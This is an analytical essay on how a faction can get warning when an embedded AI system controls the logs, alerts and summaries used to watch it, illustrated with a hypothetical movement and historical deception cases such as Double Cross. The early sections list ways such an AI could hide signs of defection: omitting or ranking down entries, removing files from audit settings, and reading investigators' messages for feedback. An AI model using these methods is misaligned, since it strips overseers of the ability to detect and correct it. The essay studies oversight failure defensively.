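# When an embedded AI ally controls the channels used to monitor it

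## Warning channels and what it means to control one

Warning intelligence is the work of telling leaders, while they can still respond, that another party is preparing to act against them. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) dates its start as a separate discipline to the early Cold War, when American officials feared a surprise attack without a declaration of war. The party being watched is usually a rival state and sometimes an ally, but in either case the watchers rely mostly on their own agents, intercepts and clerks.

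A faction (a government, party, army or movement) may accept an AI system's help against a rival and build the system into its own analysis, record-keeping and communications without fully trusting it. The system is then an embedded AI ally. If it defects, meaning that it turns against the faction or starts preparing to, some of the evidence may pass through the system itself. Controlling a channel can mean having any of several different powers over it, and how much the faction can still find out depends on which of them the system has.

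### The Coastal League and its AI

Suppose that a movement called the Coastal League governs three provinces and is fighting the central government for a fourth. Five people sit on its council, and the chair decides matters of security. The League took an AI system from a foreign backer because its rival had one and because it was short of analysts. The system now does four jobs:

- It drafts the intelligence summary that the chair reads each morning.
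- It keeps the access logs, the record of which account opened which file and when, along with the settings that determine which files get a log at all.
- It routes messages between the League's offices.
- It sorts the security alerts, about three hundred a day, so that the two officers in the security office see the urgent ones first.

Nobody in the League knows whether the AI has aims of its own, either from the backer or from its training. One of the League's restricted files is the plan for running the movement without the AI, which lists who would disconnect what and which offices would go back to paper. At 02:40 one Tuesday, a supply clerk's account opens that file. The clerk is on leave, and no recorded task requires opening it.

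### Warning, indicator and channel

The opening of the file is an indicator, meaning an observable event that is more likely if the ally is preparing to defect than if it is not. An indicator can still have an innocent explanation, and here the clerk may have logged in from home out of curiosity, or a badly configured backup could have left the same trace. Grabo distinguishes indicators from indications. She uses "indicator" for a step that an adversary may take before hostilities, which analysts put on a list of things to watch for, and "indication" for information that the step is under way. "Unexplained interest in the disconnection plan" could be on the League's list for years before an indication such as Tuesday's log entry appeared. Grabo counts almost anything as a possible indication, including the absence of something.

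A warning is a judgement that defection is likely which reaches someone able to act on it in time. Grabo writes that warning "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", and her main illustration is the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950. American forces had taken Chinese prisoners and identified Chinese units, and ten days before the main offensive an interagency committee reached a judgement that she thinks gave substantial warning. Nobody can now establish who read or believed that judgement, and no order went out to halt the American advance.

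A warning can also succeed only in part. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) places outcomes on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, which fits the League reasonably well. The chair might not hear about Tuesday's access until Friday, or might hear on Wednesday about "some irregular log-ins" but never learn which file was involved.

The channel is the whole path an indicator travels from the event to the person who decides. Military deception planners have mapped such paths closely because they need to know how a report reaches an enemy commander. The U.S. Army's field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) calls the path a conduit. A sensor registers something, and a transmission carries it through one or more intermediate nodes, the last of which delivers it to the decision-maker. A node that aggregates, synthesises or slants what it receives is called a filter, and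 it can change a report's content, add context or alter its timing. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) describes the people at these points, who include monitors who collect information, analysts who evaluate it, gatekeepers who decide what goes further up, and the leaders at the end. Both works describe a deceiver who sends signals in from outside the organisation, whereas in the League the party that may have something to hide works at the nodes.

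### One log entry on its way to the chair

The first step is collection, in which the file server records the opening of the file if the audit settings cover it. The file could be missing from those settings because the administrator who first wrote them left it out, or because the AI, which now maintains them, took it out.

Next the server passes the event to the log. The AI keeps the log, and a technician with administrator's rights can also change it. Everyone downstream, including any later investigator, will miss an entry lost at this stage.

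The entry then becomes one of the day's three hundred alerts. The AI's ranking determines whether the security officers see it before lunch or not at all, though an officer can also suppress it by closing it unread.

At the analysis stage, someone has to connect separate records, because a file opened at 02:40 means little until it is compared with the leave roster and the task list. The AI drafts that analysis and an officer checks it. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of AI log analysis, reports that ordinary engineering teams similarly use machine-written summaries for shift handovers and incident reports, where reading the raw logs would be impractical. Analysis can fail even when every record is intact. Grabo recounts that in 1962 one group of American analysts followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America. The two groups worked largely separately on what turned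 out to be related evidence until shortly before the discovery of the missiles in Cuba.

In the last stage, delivery, the AI writes the morning summary and routes it, the head of security decides what to raise in person, and the chair reads or skims the summary. So at each of the five stages, the AI could stop the entry, and so could at least one person.

### What control consists of

Control of a channel is the power to decide what passes along it. A party that can delete entries has control even if it has never deleted one. This power takes several forms, and each puts the chair in a different position.

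Omission leaves the entry out. Delay delivers it too late to be useful. Delay can also be unintentional, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, gives late data as an example of how monitoring tools fail. Alteration changes what the entry contains. The change can be mild and the result still true, as when the disconnection plan is described as "an administrative document". Ranking leaves the entry unchanged but places it 280th out of 300, where only someone who already knows to look for it is likely to find it. Invention adds an alarming or soothing report of something that never happened. British intelligence did this to Germany on a large scale in the Second World War, through the Double Cross System.

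The remaining form of control is choosing what to collect, which happens before the others. If the audit settings do not cover the disconnection plan, the log will have no entry for its opening on Tuesday, so there will be nothing to omit, delay or rank. An auditor can catch an omission by comparing the summary with the log, but that comparison will not reveal an event the log was never set to record.

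Filtering is using control of a channel only to withhold or play down true reports, without inventing false ones. Daniel and colleagues similarly distinguish cover, which withholds information, from lying, which adds falsehoods and tries to fix the victim's attention on them. Filtering alone is easier in one respect, because there is no false story to keep consistent with whatever else the chair may hear.

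An independent channel is one that the watched party cannot control at any stage. Suppose a guard at the door of the League's server room writes visitors' names in a paper notebook and takes it to the chair every Friday. The notebook is an independent channel. If the League then has the AI scan and summarize the notebook to save the chair time, the channel is no longer independent, because the AI controls one stage of it, even though the guard is still honest and the notebook is unchanged.

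### Read access and persuasion

Two other kinds of influence resemble control but need separate treatment. One is read access. Suppose the AI can read the security office's messages but cannot change, hold or reorder them. On Wednesday it learns that an officer has asked for Tuesday night's log. The request and its answer both arrive, but the AI now knows what the League suspects and can adjust its behaviour before the next inquiry. Students of deception call this feedback, meaning the deceiver's knowledge of whether its reports are received and believed. Daniel and colleagues treat it as a return path from target to deceiver, which the deceiver can use to adjust what it does next. Read access blocks nothing by itself, but it makes any control that the same party holds elsewhere more effective.

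Persuasion acts after the signal arrives. The chair receives the complete log entry on time, and the AI advises that it probably records a backup. If the chair agrees, the League has no warning, even though the channel worked. Daniel and colleagues list five things that can happen to a signal: the target receives it and reads it correctly, receives it garbled, receives it intact but misreads it, receives it intact but dismisses it, or never receives it. Controlling a channel can cause garbling and loss, while persuasion accounts for misreading and dismissal.

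In practice, the line between persuading the chair and controlling the channel falls within the analysis stage, because a system that drafts the analysis reports and advises in the same paragraph. A workable test is whether the chair can see the original entry beside the AI's comment on it. If the comment has replaced the entry, the AI has gone beyond persuasion and decided what the chair sees.

### Three hard cases

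Suppose a summariser is limited to forty lines and drops the 02:40 entry to stay within the limit. If the software cuts everything after the fortieth line regardless of content, control lies with whoever set the limit, not with the summariser. If the summariser chooses which forty lines to keep, it controls what passes, whether or not it has a motive. A length limit does not have to mean losing entries. The system in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of AI in security-incident analysis, splits an overlong report into segments instead of cutting it short.

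Losses of this innocent kind are common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. In medicine, nobody suspects the software of disloyalty, and the rate in intelligence work could be quite different. The difficulty of spotting an omission carries over more directly. Unlike an invented claim, an omission leaves no passage for a reader to check, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out.

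Their own detector replaces a chosen fact in the source document with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact than if it leaves it out. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, the detector scored between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the score fell to about 0.6 once they corrected for harmless rewording. Someone must also specify which fact to look for. Lin and colleagues' detector doesn't require this, because it learned from past summaries what clinicians tend to include. Both detectors need the full source record, however, and in the League the AI keeps that record.

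In the second case, the system controls four of the five channels, and the fifth is the guard's notebook. The definition applies to each channel separately, so the League still has one independent channel. It is harder to say how much that channel helps, because that depends on the event. The notebook records who walked into the server room but not remote log-ins, so it doesn't help the League assess Tuesday's event. If a stranger had walked in that night, the guard's entry might have outweighed four clean reports from the other channels.

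The U.S. Army's manual says that deception generally gets harder as the target gains more channels for confirming the real situation, but also that the target is more likely to believe a deception as the deceiver manipulates more of those channels. *The Continuing Relevance of Military Denial and Deception* adds that closing some of an opponent's channels makes him readier to trust the ones the deceiver controls. Control of four out of five channels is therefore a poor measure of how blind the chair is. It matters more which indicators the fifth channel can carry, and whether the chair would believe it when it disagrees with the other four.

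In the third case, the AI does nothing. The head of security dislikes bringing bad news to the chair and leaves the 02:40 entry out of the briefing, unprompted. *Can we talk?* (2021), a survey of employees at a large healthcare organisation, examines subordinates' reluctance to share bad news with their supervisors, which it calls the "hierarchical MUM effect". By the definition, the head of security controls the channel at the delivery stage. The channel is still independent if the AI doesn't control any stage of it, because independence concerns only the watched party. But an independent channel can be unreliable, and this one fails to deliver the warning that morning.

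Sheer volume can have the same effect as reluctance. Grabo writes that before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, American intelligence had a wealth of material, much of it highly reliable, but several important pieces apparently never reached its senior officials. The analysts could not report everything, and "some critical indications did not make the grade". She thinks errors of judgement probably did more damage, but the selection still filtered what officials saw, with no AI or enemy involved. A gap in the chair's summary could therefore come from a disloyal AI, a crude length limit, a nervous official or an overworked office.

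### The argument from control

These terms allow an exact statement of the worry about embedded AI allies.

1. Factions normally watch their allies through channels that the allies do not run.
2. An embedded AI ally stands on the channels through which its faction would watch it, and has control of them.
3. An AI ally that was defecting would use that position to keep the evidence from the faction.
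4. Therefore the absence of alarms tells the faction little about whether its AI ally is defecting.

The first premise is about how states and movements have behaved. The second is about where factions put their AI systems and what powers they give them. This is a matter of degree. Read access alone would not satisfy the premise, and control of four channels out of five might or might not. The third premise is that the AI can recognise which reports would give it away and is willing to act on that knowledge. It would not need to fabricate reports, since filtering them would be enough.

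By this argument, the League's chair, who has read forty calm summaries in a row, has hardly more reason to trust the AI than before the first one arrived. The conclusion depends on how likely forty calm summaries would be if the AI were loyal, compared with how likely they would be if it were not.

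## How states watch their allies

The argument from control begins with the claim that factions normally watch their allies through channels the allies do not run. This is usually true of states, because a government recruits its own intelligence officers, pays its own agents and edits its own summaries. An ally that wanted to suppress a report would first have to get a spy into the service that handled it. Allies do share intelligence, sometimes in large amounts, but the receiving service normally knows which reports came from the partner and can discount them.

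### The ordinary means

A state watches an ally most openly through its embassy. Its diplomats talk to ministers, opposition politicians and shopkeepers, its military attachés attend exercises and count vehicles, and they all report home in cipher. The state may also have agents in the ally's ministries, stations that intercept its radio and telephone traffic, and aircraft or satellites that photograph its bases. The ally's newspapers cost almost nothing to read. Defectors have inside knowledge, but often also a grievance, and third countries share what they have learned when it suits them.

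Each of these picks up some indicators and misses others. An army preparing to attack has to move troops, trains and fuel, which photographs can show and railway workers can count. Secret talks with the enemy leave few physical traces, so the watcher needs an agent, an intercept or a third party who talks. Withheld supplies are the easiest to notice because the partner expecting them sees that they have not arrived, though the ally can blame a strike or a bad harvest.

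These means worked for Germany when Italy changed sides in 1943. After Mussolini fell in July, his successor, Pietro Badoglio, assured Germany that Italy would fight on while his emissaries negotiated an armistice with the Allies. Germany had its own troops, commanders and diplomats in Italy, so it did not have to rely on his assurances. It moved more divisions into the country during August, and when the armistice became public on 8 September, German forces disarmed most of the Italian army within days.

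### Germany and the Soviet Union in 1941

The Soviet Union had plenty of channels to Germany, but the German invasion of 22 June 1941 still surprised it. The two countries' foreign ministers had signed a non-aggression pact on 23 August 1939. The pact bound each state not to attack the other but did not oblige either to fight for the other. The Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness* describes Stalin as having allied himself with Hitler for nearly two years, which is a little strong, but both states had reason to watch for a breach.

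The Soviet services watched Germany well. Steury's (2006) review of *What Stalin Knew*, a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received during 1940 and 1941. Publishers Weekly's notice of the book mentions Soviet spies in the German government who reported invasion plans, Soviet agents in Eastern Europe who saw German soldiers heading east, and warnings from Britain and the United States. Other reports came from as far away as Japan. Even the German ambassador in Moscow, Count von der Schulenburg, delivered a warning, which Steury calls "nothing short of bizarre".

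According to HistoryNet's review of *What Stalin Knew*, Murphy had only superficial access to the Russian archives and worked largely from published collections of documents, which Steury describes as selective. Steury also thinks Murphy is too ready to count every report as a warning of the attack. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, may have had nothing to do with an invasion, and Hitler visited two battleships on his trip to the Baltic coast in May 1941. An official reading these reports as they came in could not have known which ones historians would later count as warnings. Steury still accepts Murphy's main finding that the Soviet intelligence departments served Stalin well.

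Germany did have one channel of its own to Stalin, which it used to offer an innocent explanation for what his agents were seeing. Murphy reprints two secret letters from Hitler, found in the published Russian sources. In them, Hitler claims that he is moving troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading the British Isles, and he gives his word of honour as a head of state that Germany will not attack the Soviet Union. Some historians may doubt that the letters are genuine, though Steury finds them difficult to dismiss. They were part of a larger deception operation that Hitler partly directed himself. Because the letters admitted that the troops were there, they could mislead Stalin about what his agents' reports meant without blocking any of the reports.

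### How the warnings lost their force

Much of the damage occurred inside the Soviet system. Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that did not fit what Stalin already believed, and prospered. In March 1941 Golikov sent Stalin a survey of German intentions that included a fairly accurate outline of the coming invasion, but he concluded that documents predicting war that spring were disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

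Stalin also judged reports himself. Five days before Germany invaded, the head of state security forwarded him a report from an agent in German air force headquarters that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any moment. Stalin wrote on it, with an obscenity, that the agent was a disinformer and not a source.

Stalin's distrust of the British warnings was more reasonable. Britain was at war with Germany, and a Soviet-German war would have relieved much of the pressure on it. Churchill therefore had a motive to warn of an attack whether or not one was coming, so his warnings carried little information. Steury agrees that Stalin had no particular reason to trust either Churchill or Roosevelt.

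But that discount should have applied only to sources with the same motive. A Soviet agent in Berlin did not share Britain's motive, so when his report of German plans agreed with Churchill's, the agreement should have been some evidence that both were right. A British plot could explain both reports only if Britain had also compromised Stalin's own agents, and Stalin was suspicious enough to think that possible. According to Steury, once Stalin believed in a conspiracy to deceive him about German intentions, he took the slightest ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive as further proof of it. More reports could then do little to persuade him, because each one made the conspiracy look bigger.

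Historians disagree about Stalin's intentions. The former Soviet staff officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov argues that Stalin was planning to attack and that Germany only just struck first. He cites the build-up of Soviet troops on the border and a military doctrine that favoured rapid offensives. If he is right, Stalin was more a rival who misjudged the timing than a trusting partner. Few historians accept that the Red Army of 1941, badly supplied and still depleted by Stalin's purges, was ready for such an offensive. Franz Halder, chief of the German general staff, did not expect one, and remarked that the Soviets could hardly be counted on to "do us the favor of attacking".

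Gabriel Gorodetsky reads the same deployments differently, arguing that Stalin put troops on the frontier as a show of force while he used the pact to gain time to rebuild the army. This fits Murphy's evidence that Stalin used the intelligence, when he used it at all, to avoid provoking Germany. Soviet forces let German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep into Soviet territory and let German troops cross the border to gather information. Stalin was also sure that Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union before ending the war with Britain. Steury doubts that the dispute can be resolved, because it is about what Stalin believed rather than what he said or did, but none of these accounts depends on a shortage of intelligence reports.

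In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts argues that this pattern is general. He studied surprise attacks of the mid-twentieth century, among them Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He argues that they succeeded because political leaders did not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services failed to give any. In his view, the study of surprise has focused too much on collecting more information and too little on the harder problem of getting leaders to respond. Responding is expensive and can be dangerous. A Soviet mobilisation in May 1941 would have cost a great deal if the warnings had been false, and Stalin feared it would bring on the war he wanted to postpone.

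The thesis fits 1941 well, with two reservations. First, anyone looking back from an attack will find warnings, and they will seem clearer than they did at the time. Second, Golikov's conduct makes it hard to separate a service that warns from a leader who disbelieves, because the service had learned what Stalin would believe and edited its reports to match. The Soviet channels were entirely independent of Germany, and warning still failed. Keeping a few channels out of an ally's reach is worthwhile because it makes warning possible, but it does not change what a faction's leader is prepared to believe.

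### Iran and the Shah's security service

American reporting on Iran before the 1979 revolution is the best-known case of a state supposedly relying on an ally for information about that ally. Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi had been a partner of the United States for decades, and his security service, SAVAK, watched his opponents. The danger was that he would fall and a hostile government would replace him, as happened in February 1979. This differs from defection, because the Shah was not preparing to turn on Washington. The evidence that he might fall was inside Iran, and he had reasons to play it down.

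The conventional account appeared as early as late 1978, when The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, wrote that the Americans "appear to have relied on Savak" for much of what they knew. Later critics added that Washington had given in to the Shah's demand that American intelligence keep away from the opposition. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, a collection of declassified records, finds considerable truth in these explanations but considers them incomplete. The forecasts were bad. Lim, in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*, quotes two from a staff report that the House intelligence committee published in January 1979. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation, and a month later the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah to stay in power for another ten years.

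The CIA commissioned its own inquiry from John Devlin, a senior analyst, and Robert Jervis, a political scientist working as a consultant. Their report, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis 1979), reviewed what the agency's analysts had known between the summer of 1977 and November 1978. Jervis read the reports from the embassy, the consulates and the CIA's station in Tehran, and found that almost none of those on Iranian domestic politics came from SAVAK. He suspected that the CIA and SAVAK had mostly exchanged information about Iran's communist party, a subject he did not examine. He also came to reject the claim that Washington had agreed to leave the opposition alone and rely on SAVAK for information.

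SAVAK had gathered a great deal about the protests and kept it to itself. This simple filtering left the Americans ignorant rather than misinformed, but it also affected how much they thought they knew. Robert Bowie, who ran the CIA's analytical branch, believed that his analysts had gone wrong by relying on SAVAK. Jervis concluded that Bowie and other senior officials had probably overestimated how much information the analysts had. As far as he could tell, the agency never warned its readers how much it was missing.

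Not everything that came from SAVAK was reassuring, and some of its officials' worries reached Washington. The House staff report's notes, reproduced in the Center for Israel Education's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978*, list warnings that had appeared in Washington's daily intelligence summaries. In January 1978, one summary described growing restiveness and reported that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963. That spring, the summaries reported that SAVAK officials feared confrontations would become a growing threat to the government.

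Governments and journalists who owed the Shah less generally did not see the revolution coming any earlier, which also counts against blaming SAVAK's hold on information for most of the failure. Most diplomats, reporters and academic specialists shared the CIA's view that the Shah was strong and his opponents divided. Later reports described an Israeli warning, but Jervis could not confirm it.

Devlin and Jervis put most of the blame on that view, which had formed before the crisis and affected how the analysts read thin, ambiguous reports. As part of it, the analysts expected the Shah to use force if things became serious, and they expected the opposition to split. These beliefs were especially hard to correct because almost no event could refute either one until the regime was already unstable. When the Shah held back from a crackdown, the analysts took his restraint as a sign that the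 situation was not that serious. Throughout the period, they produced no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown.

Some of the best indicators were in plain view, and SAVAK could not have hidden them from anyone in Tehran. The CIA's *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (1979), an earlier release of the same study, discusses the bazaars, whose merchants repeatedly shut their shops for long periods in 1978. (NFAC, the National Foreign Assessment Center, was Bowie's branch.) Either the merchants supported the protests at some cost to themselves, or the protesters were strong enough to force them to close and the government could not stop it. Both possibilities were bad for the Shah. A CIA daily summary noted on 11 May that the bazaars had not closed in over a decade before that year, but later summaries did not mention this indicator again. Crowds also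 kept coming back after soldiers had shot at them, which was an equally public sign of how strongly people felt.

The Americans' poor contacts did matter for learning things they could not see from the street. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, sent recorded speeches into Iran on cassette. The CIA obtained and transcribed one. Its analysts did not know how widely the tapes circulated or how much support Khomeini had compared with more moderate clerics. But the tapes were on sale in the Tehran bazaar, and the agency's leading analyst had told the CIA station where to look. Almost none of the Americans in Iran spoke good Farsi. The CIA had two political analysts and two economic analysts for the whole country, and the two pairs seldom talked to each other.

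The Shah did control what others knew about his health. About two years before his departure, the State Department's intelligence bureau described him as "in fine health". He had lymphatic cancer, which, as Byrne notes, hardly anyone knew. Better contacts with the opposition would not have revealed it. An ally who keeps a secret among a few doctors and relatives can hide it from embassies, satellites and a free press.

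Embassy officers wrote detailed accounts of the religious opposition, but much of this material reached Washington in low-level forms that senior officials would not normally see. *Policy Perception and Misperception* says President Carter complained to his senior advisers in November 1978 about the quality of his intelligence, implying that the policy was sound. The House subcommittee disagreed. One analyst told the panel that "until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran." According to UPI's *Pointing the Finger* (1979), the subcommittee found that the administration was so set in its attitude to the Shah that it took little interest in news of his opponents.

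The Iranian case is therefore weaker evidence for the argument from control than its reputation suggests. Although the Americans depended on the Shah's government for some things and it held information back, the analysts were misled largely by their own beliefs, and they missed evidence that was outside Iranian officials' control.

### Soviet advisers in allied services

After 1945, the Soviet Union openly placed advisers from its own security service in the security ministries of its new allies in Eastern Europe. The advisers read files and steered investigations, including those behind the show trials in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Moscow also supplied Poland's minister of defence from 1949, the Soviet marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky. A Polish leader who wondered whether Moscow was about to move against him would have had to ask ministries where Soviet officers worked, including the one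 Rokossovsky ran.

Such a leader could still see some of what the ally was doing. On 19 October 1956, Soviet leaders flew to Warsaw to try to stop the Polish party from making Władysław Gomułka its head, and Soviet tank columns began to move towards the city. The Polish leaders heard about the tanks during the talks. Tanks on a public road are hard to hide, and Gomułka had supporters among the commanders of the internal security troops. The advisers could have hidden a plan that existed only on paper much more easily. Rokossovsky went back to the Soviet Union that November.

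### A narrower premise

States sometimes depend on an ally for information about that same ally, but the dependence is usually partial, since a state normally has some channels that the ally does not run. The causes are also visible beforehand. In Eastern Europe, the stronger partner imposed the dependence. In Iran, the United States wanted to keep its listening posts near the Soviet border, which monitored Soviet missile tests. It also gave Iranian politics low priority and had too few people who could follow them. The Coastal League accepted its AI partly because it was short of analysts, a weakness much like having an embassy where hardly anyone speaks Farsi. The League then went further than Washington ever did with SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, by putting the AI in charge of its own logs.

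## The Double Cross System and the German failure to detect it

During the Second World War, Germany was in a position much like the League's but didn't know it. From 1940 to 1944 its military intelligence service, the Abwehr, relied on reports from its agents in Britain, but MI5, the British security service, controlled those agents. Each was a controlled source, an agent who reports to one side while the other side decides the content of the reports. The Abwehr paid them, sent them questions and arranged the Iron Cross for at least two of them.

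*The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes how this worked. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised the agents. He wrote the book in the summer of 1945 as an internal report for MI5, with access to the files. He was judging his own work, but he did not plan to publish it then, and he admits to many missed chances.

### From captured spy to controlled source

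The first important agent was a Welsh-born electrical engineer whom MI5 code-named SNOW. Before the war he travelled to Germany on business and passed technical information to British intelligence. In 1936 the British intercepted a letter from him to a known Abwehr address in Hamburg. He then admitted that the Germans had recruited him too, and the British let him carry on. In January 1939 the Abwehr left him a radio transmitter in a suitcase at Victoria Station. The police detained him the day after Britain declared war, and he was soon sending messages to Hamburg under British direction from a cell in Wandsworth Prison.

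SNOW made later spies easier to catch. The Abwehr used his information about British identity cards to forge papers for other agents, so MI5 knew what to look for. His code also helped the British break other Abwehr messages.

Germany expected to invade in the autumn of 1940, and over twenty-five more agents landed between September and November, mostly by parachute or small boat. They typically had about £200, poor papers, and radio sets that hardly any of them could have used to contact Germany without British technical help. MI5 could use a captured spy only if it caught him before he had reported home, few people saw the capture, he agreed to cooperate, and MI5 understood his code. Many promising cases failed on one of these points. MI5 turned most of the rest by persuading them that they could save their lives by working for it. Other agents did not need to be turned. A Yugoslav code-named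 TRICYCLE told the British about the Abwehr's approach before he came to London. *MI5 in World War II*, Andrew's short history for the service's own website, puts the number of German agents whom MI5 turned at 120.

A parachutist code-named SUMMER showed how easily one man could have wrecked the scheme. In January 1941 he half-strangled his only guard, lashed a canoe to a motorcycle and set off, apparently to paddle to Europe. The motorcycle broke down, and the British caught him at Ely. From then on, MI5 assigned each agent one case officer, who was personally responsible for him and his state of mind.

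The case officer had to know everything the agent had told the Germans and everything they believed about him. If the Abwehr asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and noted what a careful spy could have seen. MI5 recorded the agent's imaginary life as well as his real one, and the files on its most famous agent, GARBO, ran to more than fifty volumes. A single captured parachutist might need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards, a housekeeper and an officer with a car.

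No message went to Germany without written approval. MI5 could not give this approval itself, because it could not judge how useful, say, the location of an aircraft factory might be to the enemy. In January 1941 the directors of intelligence and MI5 therefore set up the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. Its members came from the armed services, home defence, MI5 and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. They met weekly from 2 January 1941 to 10 May 1945, 226 times in all. They considered the harm each disclosure might do, and they tried to stop the agents from contradicting one another or agreeing too closely.

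Answering the Germans' questions was slow work. If they asked about the airfield at Northolt, MI5 first found out what a spy could have learned. The Air Ministry might then strike out three-quarters of it, and MI5 had to invent something to fill the gap and get that approved too.

### What the truth cost

The Abwehr would accept an important lie only from an agent whose earlier reports had held up. Masterman writes that a lie needs "a firm foundation of previous truth", and building it took months and often years. Until then, Britain gave away information and committed staff to running the agent for little return. The British were strongly tempted to use agents early, since any naval officer would have sacrificed one at once to save a ship.

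In 1942 the army command responsible for defending Britain asked whether the double agents were giving Germany too much true information. It suggested that Britain might do better to abandon them and leave Germany with the difficult job of building a new network. Masterman thinks the harm was usually modest, because many agents established themselves without giving away anything especially secret. But he was not a neutral judge, and the value to Germany of hundreds of small true facts is hard to calculate.

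The British could limit the harm of giving the Germans true information by delivering it too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, GARBO wrote a letter warning of them. It was postmarked before the landings, but the British held it back until the troops were ashore. The information impressed the Germans, although they could no longer use it. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, MI5 let GARBO report that the invasion of France was under way. The Abwehr's radio operator in Madrid was not listening, so the Germans did not receive the warning until morning, and GARBO could complain that they had wasted it.

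### One German source out of six

German information about Britain came mainly from six sources:

- air reconnaissance
- wireless intercepts
- prisoners of war
- knowledge from before 1940, checked against the current press
- neutral embassies and legations
- agents

Masterman's best-known sentence, that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country", claims control of Germany's spies, not of everything Germany knew. He limits the claim to the period between the fall of France in mid-1940 and the return of the British armies to France in 1944. Early in 1940, a German could still visit England to negotiate the sale of a patent bandage. After June, the only legal routes into the country ran through Sweden and Portugal, and Britain could watch those closely.

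The other five sources limited what the agents could say. An agent could not safely report a nonexistent invasion fleet in a harbour that a German aircraft might photograph, unless someone had put dummy landing craft there. He had more freedom with details that a photograph would not reveal, such as which army a division belonged to.

Britain could sometimes plant false information in the other sources as well. In 1941 a Welsh agent known as G.W. used the Spanish embassy to pass Germany a folder of doctored papers on air-raid damage. The papers exaggerated the weakness of British airfields, because the British Air Ministry preferred bombs to fall there rather than on towns and factories. In a German Air Ministry file that the British captured in 1945, the ministry's analyst drew the conclusion they wanted. But the file is dated August 1941, when most of the German air force had gone east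 to fight the Soviet Union, so the analyst's advice may have changed few raids.

Germany also had good independent evidence that it did not use. When it began firing V-1 flying bombs at London in 1944, it fitted some of them with radio transmitters, whose signals showed that the bombs were falling short. The Germans instead believed the British-run agents, who made the bombs seem to be overshooting by reporting too many hits in the north and west of the city and too few in the south and east.

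### Feedback from decrypts

MI5 could see how the Germans received its double agents' reports because the codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the Abwehr's radio traffic. When an Abwehr station in Madrid or Lisbon forwarded an agent's report to Berlin, MI5 could often read the forwarded version and sometimes Berlin's opinion of it. Masterman refers to the decrypts only as "secret sources", since the codebreaking was still secret when his book came out. Andrew calls Bletchley's support for the system "indispensable".

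Decrypts helped bring GARBO to MI5's attention. Early in 1942 they showed Germany making elaborate preparations to intercept a Liverpool-to-Malta convoy that GARBO, then working alone in Lisbon, had invented.

The decrypts also settled whether the Germans trusted BRUTUS, a Polish officer who had led a secret network in occupied France. The Germans had caught him, thought they had converted him, and let him "escape" to Britain in 1942. MI5 trusted him but was afraid the Germans did not. If they suspected that he had gone back to the Allies, they could treat whatever his messages steered them away from as the truth. For a year MI5 avoided using him for deception about military operations. It changed its mind in January 1944, because the decrypts showed that the Germans did trust him.

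MI5 also had cruder signs. The Abwehr's questions showed what it did not know, and its payments, which totalled about £85,000 over the war, showed roughly how much it valued each agent.

### The agents who were not there

For much of the war MI5 underestimated the strength of its position, because it believed that Germany had other agents in Britain, perhaps many, whose reports could expose the double agents. One recruit of the German consul in New Orleans, for example, had instructions to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until somebody approached him, which suggested that Germany already had someone in London to make contact.

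The evidence against this belief built up slowly. The Germans gave TRICYCLE the name of their best and most secret agent in Britain, who was already working for MI5. Probably only one parachutist escaped capture for long. He took lodgings in Cambridge, apparently never managed to contact Germany, and killed himself when his money ran out. The decrypts finally convinced MI5 that it controlled the whole network.

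By then MI5 had wasted opportunities, which Masterman attributes to "a pardonable excess of caution". It had limited its lies for fear that German agents outside its control might contradict them, though no such agents existed. This is the best evidence in the case for the value of an independent channel, since the possibility of one restrained the deceiver for years. But the restraint depended on MI5 not knowing whether such agents existed, and the decrypts showed that they did not.

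In the autumn of 1943, the British discovered that OSTRO, a German in the Iberian Peninsula, was selling reports to the Abwehr from agents in England whom he had made up. His channel was independent of MI5 but still worthless as evidence, because he based his reports on rumour and guesswork. Some on the British side thought his errors could only confuse Germany. The Twenty Committee was more worried that Berlin would prefer his reports to GARBO's, or that he would name the real invasion beaches by luck. It considered several schemes to get rid of him, but none worked, and he carried on until the end of the war.

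### Why the Abwehr defended its agents

Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run an agent, and his standing, and presumably his income, depended on how good his agents seemed. When Berlin doubted an agent, the officer who ran him defended him most strongly. Some officers also made money directly. In 1941 TRICYCLE arranged for Germany to pay dollars abroad in exchange for £20,000 in London. The £20,000 was supposed to finance another agent, and Abwehr officials apparently kept a share of the dollars.

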